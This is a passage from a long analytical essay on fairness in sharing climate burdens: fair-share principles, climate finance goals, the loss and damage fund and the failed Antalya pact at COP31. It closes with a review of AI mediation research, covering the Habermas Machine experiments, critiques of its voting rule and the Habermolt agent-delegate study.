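| | North | Middle | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers from the original menu | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
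| Scaled up to cover the cost | 43 | 43 | 14 | 100 |
| Offers with the equal charge added | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Scaled up to cover the cost | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

North's bill falls by more than half. Middle pays 17 more and South 6 more, although both chose the same principles as before and neither supports the new one. An equal charge takes as much from a subsistence farmer as from a banker, even though it sounds egalitarian. Middle and South would therefore have good reason to exclude it from the options, but North could reasonably question their right to do so.

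The method is more vulnerable to this than an average is. If the countries averaged the four principles, adding the equal charge would save North about 9 instead of 23. The method's one advantage over an average is that a principle nobody chooses has no effect. A country can't improve its position by filling the menu with slightly different versions of the same idea, but it can gain a lot by getting one extreme principle accepted. A mediator, human or AI, who let the parties choose freely from a menu would therefore still influence the outcome by deciding what was on it.

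Real calculations show the same effect. When rating national pledges, Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen cut the menu from five approaches to three (capability, responsibility and equal per capita). With three, the United States had to improve its 2030 target by 38% of its 2010 emissions, compared with about 30% with all five. For China, the figures were 89% and about 77%. Part of the difference may come from another setting, because countries chose an approach by their total emissions up to 2100 under the longer menu and by their 2030 emissions under the shorter one. But the direction of the menu effect is clear, since the longer menu generally gave developed countries better ratings and other countries worse ones.

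### Hidden choices

Researchers were already arguing about which fair-share approaches to compare before this study appeared. An earlier study led by Robiou du Pont (2017) had compared pledges with five approaches and suggested that the EU's pledge was more equitable than those of India and China. In *Comment on cascading biases against poorer countries in Robiou du Pont*, Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues (2018) objected that the choice of approaches had largely determined this result. The 17 signatories included the philosophers Henry Shue and Peter Singer.

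They objected mainly to grandfathering, which was one of the five approaches and also entered two others, capability and equal per capita, through a gradual transition from current emissions. Because the remaining emissions budget is so small, the transition used up nearly half of it before the stated principle fully applied. Pure grandfathering would give each American nine times the allowance of each Indian. The study also left out the approach based only on responsibility. Its list of approaches seemed authoritative because the categories came from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. But the IPCC had borrowed them from a single paper to organise the available data, and that paper warned that the literature covered only a small part of the possible approaches.

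*Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement* (Dooley et al., 2021), written by many of the same people, extended the criticism to the whole field. They reviewed 16 studies and concluded that ten were presented as neutral, usually by covering a supposedly complete range of views or by merging several into one score. The other six made their ethical choices explicit.

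Somebody has to decide which views a range of fair shares includes, even when the range is wide and the researchers seem to be modestly leaving the decision to others. A reader who sees only the range may assume that every point in it has equal moral support. Dooley and colleagues also argue that some principles can't sensibly be averaged. People can compromise between responsibility and capability, but a rule that guarantees everyone's basic needs loses its point if mixed with one that protects the advantages of the rich. They want researchers to state their values openly, keep the losses of vulnerable people visible, and inform political debate instead of replacing it.

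The 2018 method answers some of these objections. Its ratings leave out grandfathering as a principle, and it does not average anything. Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen say that they do not endorse all principles as equally good and are only offering a benchmark that reflects how the Paris Agreement works. But their shorter list also drops the approach that protects a right to develop, and Dooley and colleagues criticise them for excluding need as a statistical outlier. Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen give somewhat different reasons, namely that the approach depends heavily on forecasts of emissions without climate policy and that the list already covers responsibility and capability. Their explanation is reasonable, but the method still leaves poor countries without an argument that many of them consider central.

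By 2025 Robiou du Pont had accepted much of the criticism of grandfathering and extended it to studies that never mention the principle but have the same effect because they start from current emissions. The later study also answers a practical defence of grandfathering, that high emitters need larger allowances because cutting emissions at home costs them more. They do not need larger allowances if they can pay for cheaper cuts abroad.

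The critics' preferred tools also involve contestable choices. Tom Athanasiou, who signed the 2018 letter, works for the Climate Equity Reference Project, whose calculator gave China its good rating. According to Robiou du Pont and colleagues, the calculator also implies that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have a right to international climate support, despite their high incomes. This does not refute the critics, who never said their approach was neutral, but it does mean that being open about values will not settle which values to use.

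Benito Müller, who devised the preference score, signed the letter and co-wrote the 2021 paper. In 2001 he had argued that even grandfathering could be justified by need, but the 2021 paper says it is not a defensible general principle of equity. If specialists can move between these positions, or hold some version of both, a mediator should not expect an undisputed list of legitimate principles. Grandfathering may still be easier to remove than the other principles, because no country openly supports it, although many developed countries have set targets that match it.

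### Narrowing the menu by law

The treaties that states have signed mention only some fairness principles, so the law might be a less partisan basis for choosing which ones to include. Rajamani and colleagues tested the fairness arguments in 168 pledges against the principles of international environmental law. They found support for arguments based on past emissions, emissions per person, income per person, and the special situation of the poorest countries and small islands. They found no support for the claim, made by 52 countries outside those two groups, that their share of the world's emissions is too small to matter. Any country can make its share look small, and countries that could make this argument produce most of the world's emissions.

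The researchers then applied the same test to more than 40 effort-sharing studies. They rejected approaches that relied heavily on grandfathering and those that placed cuts wherever they were cheapest. They considered cost a good guide to where cuts should happen, but not to who should be responsible for them. The test excludes the Triptych approach because it requires more from countries with more potential to cut, yet EU members had found that approach useful in 1997. Governments can evidently use a formula to agree on a division even if it would fail a legal test of fairness.

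The law did not narrow the range much. Excluding the rejected approaches lowered the most lenient shares for the United States and Japan by only a few percent. If every country took the most lenient share that remained, the world would emit 63 billion tonnes in 2030, about twice the limit for 1.8°C and nearly three times the limit for 1.5°C. To close the gap, the researchers moved each country down its own range by the same proportion, 56% for 1.8°C and 72% for 1.5°C. The shares of most large developed countries then fell to around zero or below. In the G20, only India could emit more than it did at the time.

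This last step resembles the tightening in the 2018 method, and it treats countries less equally than it seems to. Suppose researchers put one country's fair allowance between 0 and 100 units and another's between 40 and 60. Moving each country 56% of the way from the top of its range to the bottom takes 56 units from the first and about 11 from the second. A country therefore loses more when researchers disagree more about its fair allowance, which is hard to justify as a principle of justice.

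Applying the legal test also required judgment. Rajamani and colleagues acknowledged that no principle of environmental law directly supports equal per capita approaches, but kept them because human rights law arguably does. Leaving them out would have changed the results little.

Courts have also had to judge a country's fair share without an agreed principle. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut emissions by at least the minimum of a range that the IPCC had drawn from 16 studies. The judges could avoid choosing a principle, but the range they used already reflected the researchers' choices. Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen add that if courts everywhere required only the minimum, the combined cuts would be too small.

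### What the International Court of Justice decided

The International Court of Justice addressed the question more directly in its unanimous advisory opinion of July 2025. It said judges may use equity to interpret the law but not to override it. In the Court's view, the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities expresses equity and requires the burden to be shared fairly. The distribution should take into account each state's past and current emissions, its capabilities, and its national circumstances, including its level of development.

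This gives legal weight to both responsibility and capability. But the Court declined to apply the "polluter pays" principle, because the climate treaties do not mention it and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them. Past emissions are therefore one factor in judging what a state must do, but they do not automatically determine its share of the costs.

The Court also held that a country's status as developed or developing is not fixed and depends on its present circumstances. It described a middle group, between the richest and poorest states, that has developed considerably since 1992 and includes some countries that now emit a great deal and are able to do more. It did not name these countries or say when a country joins the group.

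The Court said that each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition, and that the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, which it considered the Paris Agreement's primary goal. This went further than many governments had wanted, and some had argued that the content of a pledge was up to them. Every state must do its utmost, under a standard of care that is strict but varies with its past emissions, level of development and circumstances. UNEP has since found that the world will overshoot 1.5°C, which makes it harder to say what an adequate pledge would now be.

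The opinion weakens the case for a completely free choice of principle. Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen had suggested that the treaty's reference to national circumstances might cover a country's current level of emissions, which would give grandfathering some support. The Court instead linked the phrase to development, but did not rule on grandfathering itself. In the three-country example, its reasoning would mean that offers adding up to 70 are not enough, that North's past emissions and wealth both count against it, and that Middle cannot rely on having once been poor. It would not settle whether North should contribute 43, the result when each country chooses its own principle, or 47, the result under an equal blend of the three principles.

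## Climate finance: from one collective target to the failed Antalya pact

Rich countries could meet the strictest fair-share targets only by paying for emissions cuts in other countries. Developing countries also need money to adapt to a warmer climate and recover from disasters. Governments have twice agreed on how much climate finance should reach developing countries each year, but they have never agreed on how much each donor should give.

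### The $100 billion goal

The 1992 convention obliges about two dozen rich countries, listed in its Annex II, to provide money. It mentions "the importance of appropriate burden sharing among the developed country Parties" but gives no amounts or method. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, developed countries committed to jointly mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020, from "a wide variety of sources, public and private". Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, had backed the figure the day before the conference was due to end. The figure was a political offer, not an estimate of what developing countries needed, and no formula divided it among the donors.

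Suppose three donors jointly owe 100 and pay 40, 30 and 20, which leaves them 10 short. If they had agreed on shares of 50, 30 and 20, the first donor would be responsible for the shortfall. If they had agreed on 40, 40 and 20, the second would be. Without agreed shares, each donor can say that the others should have paid more.

Researchers at ODI, a think tank in London, calculated the missing national shares from income, population and past emissions. They estimated that the United States owed more than 40% of the total and paid far less. But the United States had never accepted those criteria, so this share was ODI's opinion rather than a commitment the country had broken.

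The OECD, which tracks progress towards the goal, counted $52 billion in 2013 and $83 billion in 2020, the deadline year. Donors first exceeded the goal in 2022, with $116 billion. By then governments had extended the goal to 2025.

The 2022 figure is disputed because the parties to the convention have no binding definition of climate finance. Suppose a donor supports a solar plant with a grant of 10 and a loan of 60, and this persuades a private company to invest another 30. By the OECD's method, all 100 count towards the goal. But the developing country has to repay the loan. If the loan's easy terms save it 15 compared with borrowing from a bank, the donor has given away only 25.

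Loans made up more than two thirds of the public money in 2022. Oxfam estimated the true value of that year's finance at $28 billion to $35 billion, counting roughly what donors give away and discounting projects with only a minor climate purpose. India's finance ministry made a similar complaint in 2015, countering an OECD estimate of about $57 billion a year with a figure of $2.2 billion. Donors also decide which projects to report. Reuters found in 2023 that they had included a coal plant in Bangladesh, a hotel in Haiti and a chain of chocolate shops in Asia.

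The OECD's total fairly measures the promise as donors worded it, since the accord allowed money from almost any source, while Oxfam's better measures what the promise cost them. Better accounting would not settle which total matters, because the accord did not specify whether rich countries owed developing countries money at their own expense or only a flow of investment.

### The $300 billion goal

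At COP29 in Baku in November 2024, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, "with developed country Parties taking the lead". In the final text, they also called on "all actors" to work towards the $1.3 trillion a year that developing countries had asked for.

The wording draws on Article 9 of the Paris Agreement, whose first three paragraphs treat different countries differently.

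| Paragraph | Who it covers | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | Developed countries | They "shall" provide money to developing countries |
| 9.2 | Other countries | It encourages them to provide support voluntarily |
| 9.3 | Developed countries | They "should" take the lead in mobilising money from many sources |

"Taking the lead" comes from the third paragraph, which is weaker than the first and gives no number. Developed countries would clearly be taking the lead if they raised $290 billion of the $300 billion, and arguably if they raised $160 billion. The text also does not divide their share among them, so when the United States left the Paris Agreement, no rule determined who should replace its contribution.

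Developed countries wanted China, the Gulf states and other wealthier countries outside Annex II to become donors, but those countries refused to take on an obligation. The compromise encourages developing countries to contribute without changing their status. It also lets countries count all the climate lending of the multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank. If rich shareholders account for 70% of a bank's resources, a climate loan of 100 added 70 to the old goal but can add 100 to the new one. China's stake in these banks can therefore help meet the goal even though China has not agreed to pay anything. China had already announced in Baku that it had provided and mobilised about $24 billion for other developing countries since 2016, and it was careful not to describe this as a treaty duty.

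India objected as soon as the conference president declared the text adopted. Its delegate, Chandni Raina, said she had asked to speak before the decision but was not given the chance. She called the document an "optical illusion". India considered the sum far too small and 2035 too late, and it objected that developed countries could meet the goal partly with private investment and other countries' money. Nigeria, Bolivia and Cuba also criticised the deal.

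India's objection to the size of the goal had merit. With inflation of 2.5% a year, $300 billion in 2035 would buy what about $229 billion bought in 2024. UNFCCC's draft of the COP31 cover decision puts the needs that developing countries have costed in their pledges at $455 billion to $584 billion a year until 2030. Governments have an incentive to estimate their needs generously, but the goal would fall well short even if the true figure were a third below the top of that range.

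### A fund without liability

Loss and damage is the UN's term for harm from climate change that countries cannot prevent or adapt to, such as a flood that destroys a town. In 1991, before the convention existed, Vanuatu proposed an insurance pool for such harm on behalf of small island states. Industrialised countries would finance the pool, with half of each country's share based on its national income, as a measure of capability, and half on its carbon dioxide emissions, as a measure of responsibility. Industrialised countries did not accept the proposal.

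Developed countries feared that paying for loss and damage would amount to admitting legal responsibility for it. In 2015 they agreed to an article on loss and damage in the Paris Agreement only alongside a decision stating that it "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Funding for loss and damage reached the formal agenda of COP27 in Egypt in 2022 on a similar understanding. That conference agreed to create the UNFCCC's Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, and COP28 in Dubai put it into operation a year later.

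Excluding liability made it easier for new donors to contribute, because paying did not mean admitting guilt. The United Arab Emirates, which has no obligation to pay under the convention, pledged $100 million in Dubai, as much as Germany did. The United States pledged $17.5 million. But the fund has no formula for contributions and no required total, and the amounts have stayed small. The table uses figures from Climate Funds Update (2026) for total pledges and from Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*, for the position in July.

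| The fund's money in 2026 | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Total pledges by March | 817 |
| Pledges without a signed agreement, 7 July | 197 |
| Signed contributions not yet received, 7 July | 128 |
| Resources available, 7 July | 474 |
| Requests from developing countries | 2,800 |
| Set aside for those requests | 342 |

Four countries added only $16 million in pledges during 2025. In July 2026, developed countries on the fund's board rejected a pledging event for that year. They also wanted the board's decision to use "encouraging" rather than "urging" when it called for new contributions. The wording mattered because the 2023 decision urges developed countries to pay but only encourages others, a distinction Saudi Arabia wanted to preserve. The board chose "urging" and referred to the 2023 decision.

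Countries can also cut their pledges. Richard Sherman, a South African board member, warned against "spending what we actually don't have" when part of the fund's money was in promissory notes. The World Bank, which manages the money, replied that such notes are legally binding. Palmuu links Sherman's worry to the UK's halving of its pledge to another UN fund, the Green Climate Fund, earlier that year.

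The first emergency request came from Nepal, where a flood struck on 26 August 2026. Nepal's finance and environment ministers wrote to the fund five days later, according to Awale, in *Not the best climate for climate finance*. The board held an emergency meeting on 22 October and provisionally set aside about $20 million. Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a press release from a campaign for a larger fund, compares this with the government's minimum estimates of $2.69 billion in losses and $4.71 billion in recovery costs. The grant would cover about 0.7% of the losses or 0.4% of the recovery costs. The campaign's convener, Harjeet Singh, said that developed countries supported the grant but insisted that it must not set a precedent.

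Nepal still had to submit a funding proposal for the board to approve. Il Post's *Il fondo per i danni climatici non ha ancora ripagato nessuno* (2026) reported that by 11 November, four years after governments agreed to create the fund, this was the only aid the fund had reserved, and the money had not arrived. Bittle's *Nepal hoped for flood aid at COP31. It got nothing* (2026) reported that Nepal then left COP31 without any flood aid.

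Some of the delay comes from building a new institution. Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year and what comes next* describes a board meeting in Barbados where members still had not agreed on the fund's first work plan the day before the meeting was due to end. One member told her colleagues she was prepared to lock them in the room until they decided, and they reached a deal by the next day. The shortage of money, by contrast, arose because the wording that made the fund acceptable to rich countries also removed the strongest argument for making them pay, and no other argument replaced it.

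### Tripling an unstated amount

In 2021, governments urged developed countries to at least double their finance for adaptation from its 2019 level by 2025, which meant about $40 billion a year. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, they called for efforts to "at least triple" adaptation finance by 2035. The sentence making that call doesn't specify who should make the efforts or what amount they should triple.

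Tripling the $40 billion target would give $120 billion a year. Tripling the $26 billion that UNEP estimated developing countries received in international public finance for adaptation in 2023 would give $78 billion. Because no baseline was specified, the goal could differ by $42 billion a year depending on which figure was used. Even $120 billion is well below the $305 billion a year needed for adaptation up to 2035, according to the UNFCCC's draft.

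At COP31 many developing countries wanted to settle the matter at $120 billion. The conference agreed on neither a baseline nor a path to the target, and negotiators dropped the proposed language from the final adaptation text, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026), which reports the views of the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank. New pledges to the Adaptation Fund, an older UN fund, came to about $50 million in Antalya. *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (Thwaites, 2026) records that the fund's target for 2026 is $300 million and that donors had already missed the same target three years in a row.

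### Two accounts of Antalya

COP31 ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, two days late. Turkey hosted the conference and Australia ran the negotiations. Together they proposed the Antalya pact, a "cover decision" meant to sum up the political results.

*COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the final draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal, called for deep and rapid emission cuts, and set an aim of meeting 35% of the world's final energy demand with electricity by 2035. The draft also called for much more carbon capture. It did not mention a transition away from fossil fuels, a phrase that governments had first agreed on in Dubai in 2023.

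Carbon Brief reported that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours because it was too weak on fossil fuels and finance. Many developing countries were also unhappy about the lack of progress on finance.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026) give a very different account in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for Third World Network, which advocates for developing countries. They report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its weakness on finance and their view that it already favoured the EU's priorities. Several of their negotiating groups had not been consulted since 19 November, and delegates saw no new texts from then until the early hours of 22 November. People in the corridors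 began to wonder whether the presidency was talking only to developed countries.

The accounts differ mainly on whether the EU was right to refuse the text. Chatterjee and Kung rely heavily on unnamed sources for what happened in closed meetings, but their complaints about late texts and poor consultation are specific, and Carbon Brief also calls the ending chaotic. The charge of brinkmanship is one-sided, however, because each side was threatening to block text that the other wanted. Chatterjee and Kung themselves report that some developing countries told the Australian team they would refuse to join a consensus if the decision included voluntary initiatives, such as the fossil fuel "roadmap" that Brazil had launched after COP30.

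It is also unclear how much support each side had. The EU reportedly claimed that 130 countries backed its request. Chatterjee and Kung reply that the groups opposing it contained more than 100 countries. The convention has only 198 parties, so these numbers can't both be right. Some least developed countries and small island states supported the EU while others in the same groups did not, so counting whole groups is a poor measure of support.

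*Antalyas doppeltes Versagen* (2026), an essay from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, blames both oil producers for obstruction and developed countries, led by the EU, for refusing to negotiate seriously on central questions. It also argues that adopting no text was better than adopting a bad one that would set a precedent.

### What passed and what did not

The collapse of the pact did not stop countries from adopting decisions on separate agenda items.

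| Item | Result at COP31 |
|---|---|
| Climate finance work programme | Adopted, for 2027 and 2028 |
| Just transition (help for workers and communities affected by the shift to clean energy) | Programme extended by three years; talks on the structure and funding of a new mechanism continue in June 2027 |
| Global goal on adaptation | Adopted, without a baseline or path for tripling finance |
| National adaptation plans | Adopted |
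| Adaptation Fund | Adopted |
| Making all finance flows consistent with climate goals | Adopted |
| Technology | Seven decisions adopted, including one on the host of the Climate Technology Centre |
| Loss and damage | Decisions adopted on the fund and related bodies |
| Antalya pact | Not adopted |
| Work programme on cutting emissions | No consensus; deferred to the next session |
| Guidance on national pledges | No consensus; deferred to the next session |
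| How the UN climate talks make decisions | No consensus; deferred to the next session |
| Effects of climate policies on other countries | No consensus |
| Guidance to the Global Environment Facility, another fund | No consensus |

A draft rule of procedure automatically places the deferred items on the next agenda. Several adopted decisions also postponed the difficult questions. The loss and damage decisions strengthened the institutions, but *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that developed and developing countries remained far apart on how much money those institutions should receive and how predictable it should be.

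### Fossil fuels and finance were separate disputes

The alliances at Antalya changed with the subject and did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. On fossil fuels, the EU, the UK and some small island and least developed countries wanted clearer language. The Arab Group, the African Group and the Like-minded Developing Countries (which include India and China) opposed putting the roadmap in the decision. Opponents told the presidency they wanted no signals that would hurt their economies, and one accused the EU of hypocrisy for buying African gas. In the separate talks on cutting emissions, Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft decision, according to Down To Earth.

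Developing countries stood together against the donors on finance. *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028* (Palmuu, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, Kenya, India and Honduras presented a joint text on behalf of their groups, and that the Maldives supported it for the small island states. At one point, Switzerland, New Zealand and the EU wanted no text at all. The small island states' group thus sided with Saudi Arabia on finance, even though some of its members sided with the EU on fossil fuels.

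The EU cared most about the fossil fuel dispute and most developing countries about the finance dispute, so in principle both sides could have gained by giving way on the other's priority. But oil exporters stood to lose from a shift away from oil and had little to gain from climate finance. An offer of money would probably not have won them over, and they could have blocked the deal because it required consensus. The EU may also have had little extra money to offer. Neither account suggests that negotiators came close to such a bargain.

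### What vague wording made possible

Diplomats sometimes leave a text vague deliberately so that governments with opposing views can all accept it, a practice they call constructive ambiguity. The climate finance goals are an example. A dispute over donors' shares might well have prevented any promise in Copenhagen. The goal gave campaigners and developing countries a number to hold donors to, and the reported total more than doubled between 2013 and 2022. It's hard to say how much of the increase the goal caused, since development banks were expanding their climate lending for other reasons as well.

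As a result, the question of who should pay kept coming back. In Baku, negotiators had to decide whether China should pay, although they had never settled which rich countries should. They agreed on wording that had developed countries "taking the lead". In Belém, developing countries asked for talks devoted to Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, which covers only developed countries' obligation to provide finance. The compromise was a two-year programme on climate finance, "including on Article 9.1" but "in the context of Article 9 of the PA as a whole".

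A year later in Antalya, each side relied on the half of that sentence that suited it. Developing countries wanted a decision on carrying out Article 9.1. Developed countries argued that the programme covered all of Article 9, including voluntary contributions from others, and Switzerland proposed a separate strand of work on finding new contributors. The two sides also disagreed about whether the programme had already begun. The final decision continues the programme until 2028 without settling its scope, and requires the discussions to be "non-punitive and non-prescriptive". Palmuu calls the result a big win for developing countries, but far short of what they had asked for.

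The loss and damage fund's founding decisions, by contrast, expressly exclude liability, so everyone knew what rich countries had refused to concede, even though the question of contributions remained open. This is arguably more honest than a phrase that each side can interpret as a victory. The fund still raised little money, and the dispute over "urging" and "encouraging" shows that governments kept fighting over who should pay.

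Vague wording is also harder to accept once an earlier text has been clear. At Durban in 2011, governments were able to start negotiating because the text left out the word "equity". Leaving out fossil fuels in Antalya did not work the same way, because governments had named them three years earlier and supporters of that language could see the omission as a retreat. The EU had reluctantly accepted a decision without the roadmap in Belém, but in Antalya it preferred no decision.

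## The Habermas Machine: an AI that drafts statements a group can endorse

In Antalya, governments failed to find wording that all of them would accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, for a much smaller version of that task. It reads the private opinions of about five people and drafts a statement for the group to endorse. The researchers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their reading, held that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reported experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, and much of the later work on AI mediation responds to its results.

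### How the system drafts a statement

Each member of a group gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The members never talk to each other.

One language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats the process to produce several drafts, and the group members then rank the drafts themselves.

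Each member privately writes a critique of the top-ranked draft. The system writes revised statements in response to the critiques, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the top-ranked draft and the top-ranked revision. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. If a majority prefers one statement to each of its rivals, that statement wins. If the majorities run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the rule uses the sizes of the majorities to decide. Comparing statements in pairs prevents similar ones from splitting the vote. Suppose three members each have a different favourite among three nearly identical statements, and the other two members prefer a fourth. If the group counted only first choices, the fourth statement would win with two votes to one for each of the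 others, although three of the five members like it least. Under the Schulze method, it loses each comparison by three to two.

The first model was trained on statements that participants in earlier groups had rated highly, and the second on how participants in earlier groups had ranked statements. The system is therefore trained to produce statements that people will endorse. It does not check facts, so a group with false beliefs may get a well-written statement of them.

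### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time.

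The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and longer statements tended to get better ratings. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found that members endorsed the AI's statements more strongly. A separate panel of 155 people found them clearer, more informative and less like one person's opinion. But the panel's ratings of the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly on whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

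An advantage of 56 to 44 over briefly trained amateurs doesn't show that the system can replace professional mediators. The human mediators also had no critique stage, so the test compared only first drafts. On the other hand, the 2023 experiments used Chinchilla, a language model far weaker than current ones. The AI's clearest practical advantage was speed, since it took seconds and the humans took several minutes.

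In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, members preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might favour a text they have worked on, so the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote critiques but only some of the new statements used them. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

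### Who moved, and in which direction

The researchers also measured whether members ended up closer together. They subtracted the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a group split three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person joining the larger side raises the score by 40, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

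In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups did not converge. This suggests that the drafted statements caused the convergence in mediated groups. But the people in this experiment didn't talk to each other either, so it doesn't show whether AI mediation works better than ordinary discussion. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator had written the winning statement, so the effect may come from the procedure more than from the AI.

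A mediator who seeks broad support may neglect the minority. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into numbers and placed them on a line between agreement and disagreement. They then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

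On a scale where the majority's position is +1 and the minority's is −1, the first statement is at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28. The revised text is closer to the minority but still on the majority's side. The members themselves tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. They may have been persuaded by good arguments, but they may also have felt pressure to accept a text that seems to speak for the group.

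The result may not hold for large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that their summaries consistently under-represented minority views. These were general-purpose models, working without the Habermas Machine's vote or critiques. Another AI model scored the summaries, and its scores correlated only moderately with human judgments (about 0.48).

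Even a fair statement is of little use if people refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation, describes a study of 1,850 Germans, which found that they were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. People already sceptical of AI were especially reluctant. However, the study did not show participants any AI output.

### The voting rule is a value judgment

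Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the designers treat efficiency, fairness and scale as neutral goals when each involves a political choice. How the system combines preferences is the easiest of these choices to examine. Suppose five people score three statements from 0 to 10.

| Statement | Members 1 to 3, each | Members 4 and 5, each | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
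| A | 8 | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 31 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 30 | 6 |

A wins under the Schulze method because three of the five members prefer it to both alternatives. B has the highest total, and C leaves the least satisfied member better off than A or B would. The members' opinions are the same in each case, so the choice of rule decides which statement the group sees.

Palomo Hernández calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian, meaning it maximises total satisfaction. That description fits a 2022 predecessor, which added up predicted approval, better than the Habermas Machine, which uses rankings. The designers have a good reason for the change, since adding up scores assumes that one person's 8 means the same as another's and rewards people who exaggerate. But a ranking doesn't show how strongly members 4 and 5 dislike A.

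The designers accept much of the general point. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) presents the voting rule as an adjustable part of the system that could give minorities more influence. This makes the value judgment visible, but someone still has to make it. The Schulze method seems a poor choice for a dispute like the climate talks, where any party can refuse the result, so a statement that two parties in five reject would not settle the dispute. This is an inference from the two decision rules, since nobody has run the experiment with parties who hold a veto.

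### Endorsement and deliberation

A deeper objection is that endorsing a statement is not the same as deliberating. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether that agreement is morally inclusive. Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument as a possible conflict between optimising for consensus and people's autonomy in reasoning with each other. On this reading of Habermas, people who deliberate must be open to agreement, but the goal of agreement should not shape the whole process.

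Palomo Hernández similarly argues that members of a Habermas Machine group write twice and evaluate twice, always alone, and never have to defend a view to someone who disagrees. He adds that the procedure cannot end with the finding that their positions are irreconcilable. He judged the system only from its published design, but the design supports this second point, because a ranked vote always produces a winner, even if everyone dislikes all the options.

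The comparison experiment gives the critics some further support. Groups moved closer together after reading a drafted compromise, but not after reading other people's reasons. The draft may have explained those reasons better than the people who gave them. Or people may have moved because they saw a compromise they could accept, which is useful in a negotiation but isn't the exchange of arguments that Habermas had in mind.

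The 2024 article answered part of this objection. A group statement can describe several views, and people may endorse it as the result of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement", without sharing every opinion in it. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues define common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A useful statement could therefore say that the group agrees on X and disagrees on Y, and leave Y to a vote or negotiation. Tessler and colleagues also say that the output should remain a proposal for people to criticise, approve or reject.

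This is a reasonable answer to the charge that agreement must mean uniform opinion. It is less convincing as a defence of the system they tested, because its training rewarded statements that people liked. A statement that clearly names a painful disagreement may be more useful but less popular than one that plays it down. To address this, Zaghouani proposes a design, which nobody has tested yet, that would require every draft to include a "tension" line naming unresolved conflicts of values. Participants could also trace each clause to the contributions behind it, challenge it, and veto the final text.

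### Habermolt: sending an AI to deliberate

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human participants as well as the mediator with AI. On its public website, an AI agent interviews a person, keeps notes on their views, and then joins deliberations on its own. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank them, and the Schulze method determines the winning statement. These agents are delegates in the sense used for North, Middle and South, although they do not commit their users to anything.

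By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations. The agents' opinions were more alike when they relied on stored notes (average similarity 0.745) than when they had interviewed the user about the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. The interview figure is based on only 33 opinions, but the pattern suggests that the model's own tendencies were replacing some of the users' views. Users could correct their agents at any time, yet only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but many probably never checked what their agents had written.

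The experiment also offers evidence on whether a statement must be vague to win broad support. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten deliberations. Two AI judges estimated how often each user would prefer the statement to a simple summary, and scored how concrete the statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The table gives the first judge's score, then the second's.

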